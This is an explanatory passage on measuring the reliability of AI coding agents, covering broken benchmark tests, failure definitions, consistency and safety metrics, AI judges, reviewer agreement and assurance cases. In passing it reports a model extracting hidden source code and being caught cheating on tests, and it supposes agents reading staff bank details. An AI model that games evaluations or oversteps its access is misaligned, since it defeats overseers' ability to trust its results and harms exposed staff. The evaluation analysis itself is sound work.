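METR had found tests rejecting valid patches much less often. When its maintainers reviewed rejected patches for 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one of the problems. The two results are compatible because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and those are the most likely to have bad tests. METR's sample was also small and not random.

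OpenAI found reasons to doubt the passes as well. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the wording for at least some problems, so a pass could mean that a model had seen the answer during training.

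OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it then audited. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task for a researcher, who made the final decision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Human engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

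The reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which can let an incomplete patch pass. The engineers gave this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents. OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in finding tests that unfairly lower their scores, but less to gain from reporting tests that are too easy.

Broken tasks also make high scores harder to interpret. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10.3% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be good work, but we can't tell how many from the score.

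### What counts as an agent's failure

Most of these tests check only the finished code. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim about reliability means little without a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The operating envelope is the set of conditions the claim covers, such as the intended users, kinds of input and available tools.

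Their definition of failure includes unacceptable ways of reaching a result, such as unauthorized actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. By this standard, GPT-5.6 Sol failed when it extracted the hidden source code, whatever answer it then gave. They also count a correct answer as a failure of reasoning if it follows from an invalid argument. This criterion is harder to apply. As Pan and colleagues acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may be a justification it produced afterwards, so a judge who reads it may still not know how the model reached its answer.

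On the other hand, they count it as a success when an agent detects that it lacks the information to continue and hands the task to a person. This is sensible, since a wrong guess could do much more harm. But under this rule, an agent that handed back every task would never fail. A buyer would need a separate limit on how often the agent may hand tasks back, much as engineers measure a machine's availability as well as its safety.

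In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions or a faulty tool. Predictability is whether its stated confidence predicts its success, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm this does. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

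Their measure of consistency shows what a success rate leaves out. For each task it is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and the overall figure is the average across tasks. Suppose two agents each try ten tasks many times. One succeeds in half of its attempts at every task, so its consistency is 0. The other always solves five of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its consistency is 1. Both have a success rate of 50%, but people can learn which tasks to give the second agent. An agent that always failed would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

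The safety score depends more on judgement:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues give a minor violation a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent with one serious violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as one with four minor violations. If the serious violation was deleting a user's database, that user might not consider the two agents equally safe. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages can hide rare disasters, but the safety score is itself an average. It also relies on another language model to decide whether a violation occurred.

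### Finding failures in whole sessions

AI judges are attractive because an agent's work can run to hundreds of steps and few people have time to read it all. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, looked for failures in 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, including the conversations and the agents' use of tools. A language model had already scored each session for success. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol whether each of the 1,033 sessions that scored below 70 contained a concrete failure.

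The study counted every session that scored 70 or more as free of failure. It could therefore have missed a password leak in an otherwise excellent session, although Pan and colleagues would certainly call the leak a failure. The second judge was also the model that METR had caught cheating so often. That is a reason to check its verdicts, though it doesn't make the model a bad judge of other agents' work.

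To help developers decide when to stop testing, Li and colleagues estimate the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. An older method, the Good–Turing estimate, calculates this chance by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 1,000 sessions contain 30 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the estimate is 3%. The guarantee of Li and colleagues' own method still holds if a developer checks the result after every session.

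Either way, somebody has to decide when two failures are of the same kind. The study used software to sort the failures into 538 categories. If a developer merged 20 of the 30 rare kinds in the example into more common categories, the Good–Turing estimate would fall from 3% to 1%, even though the agent's behaviour had not changed. If the developer put every failure into one category, no later failure would count as a new kind.

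They also offer ways to correct a cheap judge's mistakes by having people check some of its verdicts. A simple estimate of the failure rate shows the basic idea. Suppose an AI judge reports failures in 150 of 1,000 sessions. An expert checks a random 50 of those and confirms 40, which suggests that about 120 of the 150 are real. The expert then checks a random 100 of the other 850 and finds 4 failures, which suggests that the judge missed about 34. The corrected total of 154 is close to the judge's 150, although the judge was wrong about some 64 sessions.

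In their experiments, one such method needed expert labels for 896 sessions on average before testing could stop, compared with 3,045 when an expert labelled every session. However, the developer had to run 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. The method also assumes that the expert's verdict is correct. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, so a second expert might well have given different labels.

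### When two reviewers disagree

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 patches:

| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A passes** | 60 | 10 |
| **Reviewer A fails** | 10 | 20 |

The failure rate is 20% if a patch fails only when both reviewers reject it. It is 30% if only one reviewer's verdict counts, whichever reviewer that is, since each rejects 30 of the 100 patches. It is 40% if a rejection from either reviewer is enough. A developer could truthfully report 20%, and an unhappy customer could truthfully report 40%.

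The reviewers agree on 80 of the 100 patches, but some of that agreement could be luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is a common way to allow for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if each kept the same pass rate but gave out verdicts at random. Both pass 70% of the patches, so they would both pass a patch 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. That makes 58% in all, and kappa is

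κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. These reviewers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Kappa can be much lower when failures are rare, even if reviewers agree just as often. Suppose the reviewers both pass 78 patches, both fail 2 and still disagree about 20. They agree 80% of the time, as before, but chance alone would now produce 79% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.05. As agents improve, reviewers may agree on nearly all patches but rarely on which ones are bad.

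Kappa also does not explain why people disagree. One way to find out is to have the reviewers discuss the 20 disputed patches. Suppose that in 12 cases one of them noticed something the other missed, and after looking again they agree that 9 of these patches fail and 3 pass. The other 8 patches work, but reviewer A thinks the code is too messy to accept, so the reviewers disagree about the criterion. The failure rate is now 29% if messy code is acceptable and 37% if it is not, a much narrower range than 20% to 40%.

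Agreement can also be misleading when both judges make the same mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers what happens when similar AI models write software and check it. He suggests measuring whether they fail independently:

ρ = share of all items with a flaw that gets past the checker ÷ (share of items with a flaw × share of other people's flaws that the checker misses)

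Suppose a model puts a flaw in 100 of every 1,000 patches, and the checker misses 20% of the flaws planted by someone else as a test. If the model and checker fail independently, about 20 flawed patches will get through. If 60 get through, ρ, the actual rate divided by the expected rate, is 0.06 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20), or 3, which suggests they share blind spots. Two judges built on the same model could also agree almost perfectly, with a kappa close to 1, and both be wrong. Ghanem cites studies that found correlated errors among language models, but he says nobody has yet measured this correlation across writing, defending and attacking software together.

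### What a reliability claim has to state

"The agent is 80% reliable" could describe the hundred patches above, but so could 60% or 70%. Engineers often support such claims with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. Whether in an assurance case or a contract, a usable claim has to answer the questions that gave the different figures. For an agent that repairs a company's payroll software, it might do so like this:

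| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Criterion | A patch fails if it doesn't fix the reported bug, if it breaks something else, or if the agent opens staff records without permission |
| Judge | Two of the company's maintainers, who don't know which agent or person wrote the patch |
| Evidence | Patches and full session logs for 100 recent bug reports, with at most 25 failures |
| Conditions of use | This version of the agent, with these tools, on bugs that take a person up to two hours |
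| Disputed verdicts | A third maintainer decides and records the reason |

With the reviewers' verdicts from the earlier example, the agent would stay within the limit of 25 failures if a failure required two rejections, but not if it required one. Under the rule in the table, the result depends on the third maintainer. If she rejects 12 of the 20 disputed patches, the agent has 32 failures and exceeds the limit. Both sides can check the claim, as they can a cloud provider's service-level objective, provided they agree on the rule before they see the results.

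The session logs are necessary because the criterion covers what the agent did as well as what it produced. A maintainer who saw only the finished patch couldn't know whether the agent had opened the staff records. The claim also has to include a denominator, because twelve failures could be 3% of 400 tasks or 0.3% of 4,000 tool uses, and a supplier will probably prefer to quote the lower rate.

The conditions of use correspond to Pan and colleagues' operating envelope. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, borrows a similar idea from driverless cars, the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system should work properly. She argues that without one, nobody can realistically assess the risks of a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible uses. An agent that repairs payroll bugs well may be poor at designing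 a new payroll system.

Evidence about an agent also goes out of date, because a failure rate measured on last month's version may not apply to this month's. Pan and colleagues want developers to record every change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and to retest whatever the change affects. This could be expensive for a company whose supplier updates the agent every few weeks.

The rule for disputes should depend on why the maintainers disagree. If two of them disagree about whether a patch fixes the bug, the third can run it to check. If they disagree about whether messy code is acceptable, her vote settles that patch, but they will have the same disagreement about others. The company would do better to write down an answer and apply it to every patch, including those already judged. If it applied the answer only to disputed patches, it would be comparing results judged by different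 criteria.

A system can meet the company's requirements and still be unsafe. Khlaaf criticizes AI developers for equating safety with whether a system does what people intended, when safety engineers also ask whether it harms anyone in the process. The payroll agent's users are programmers, but it could also harm staff by exposing their bank details, and the criterion mentions staff records only because somebody thought of those staff.

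Ghanem makes a related argument that people should keep authority over the specification, because a mistake in it can pass every check based on it. If the company had left out that clause, the two maintainers and any number of AI judges could have agreed, with a kappa of 1, to accept a patch from an agent that had read everyone's bank details.
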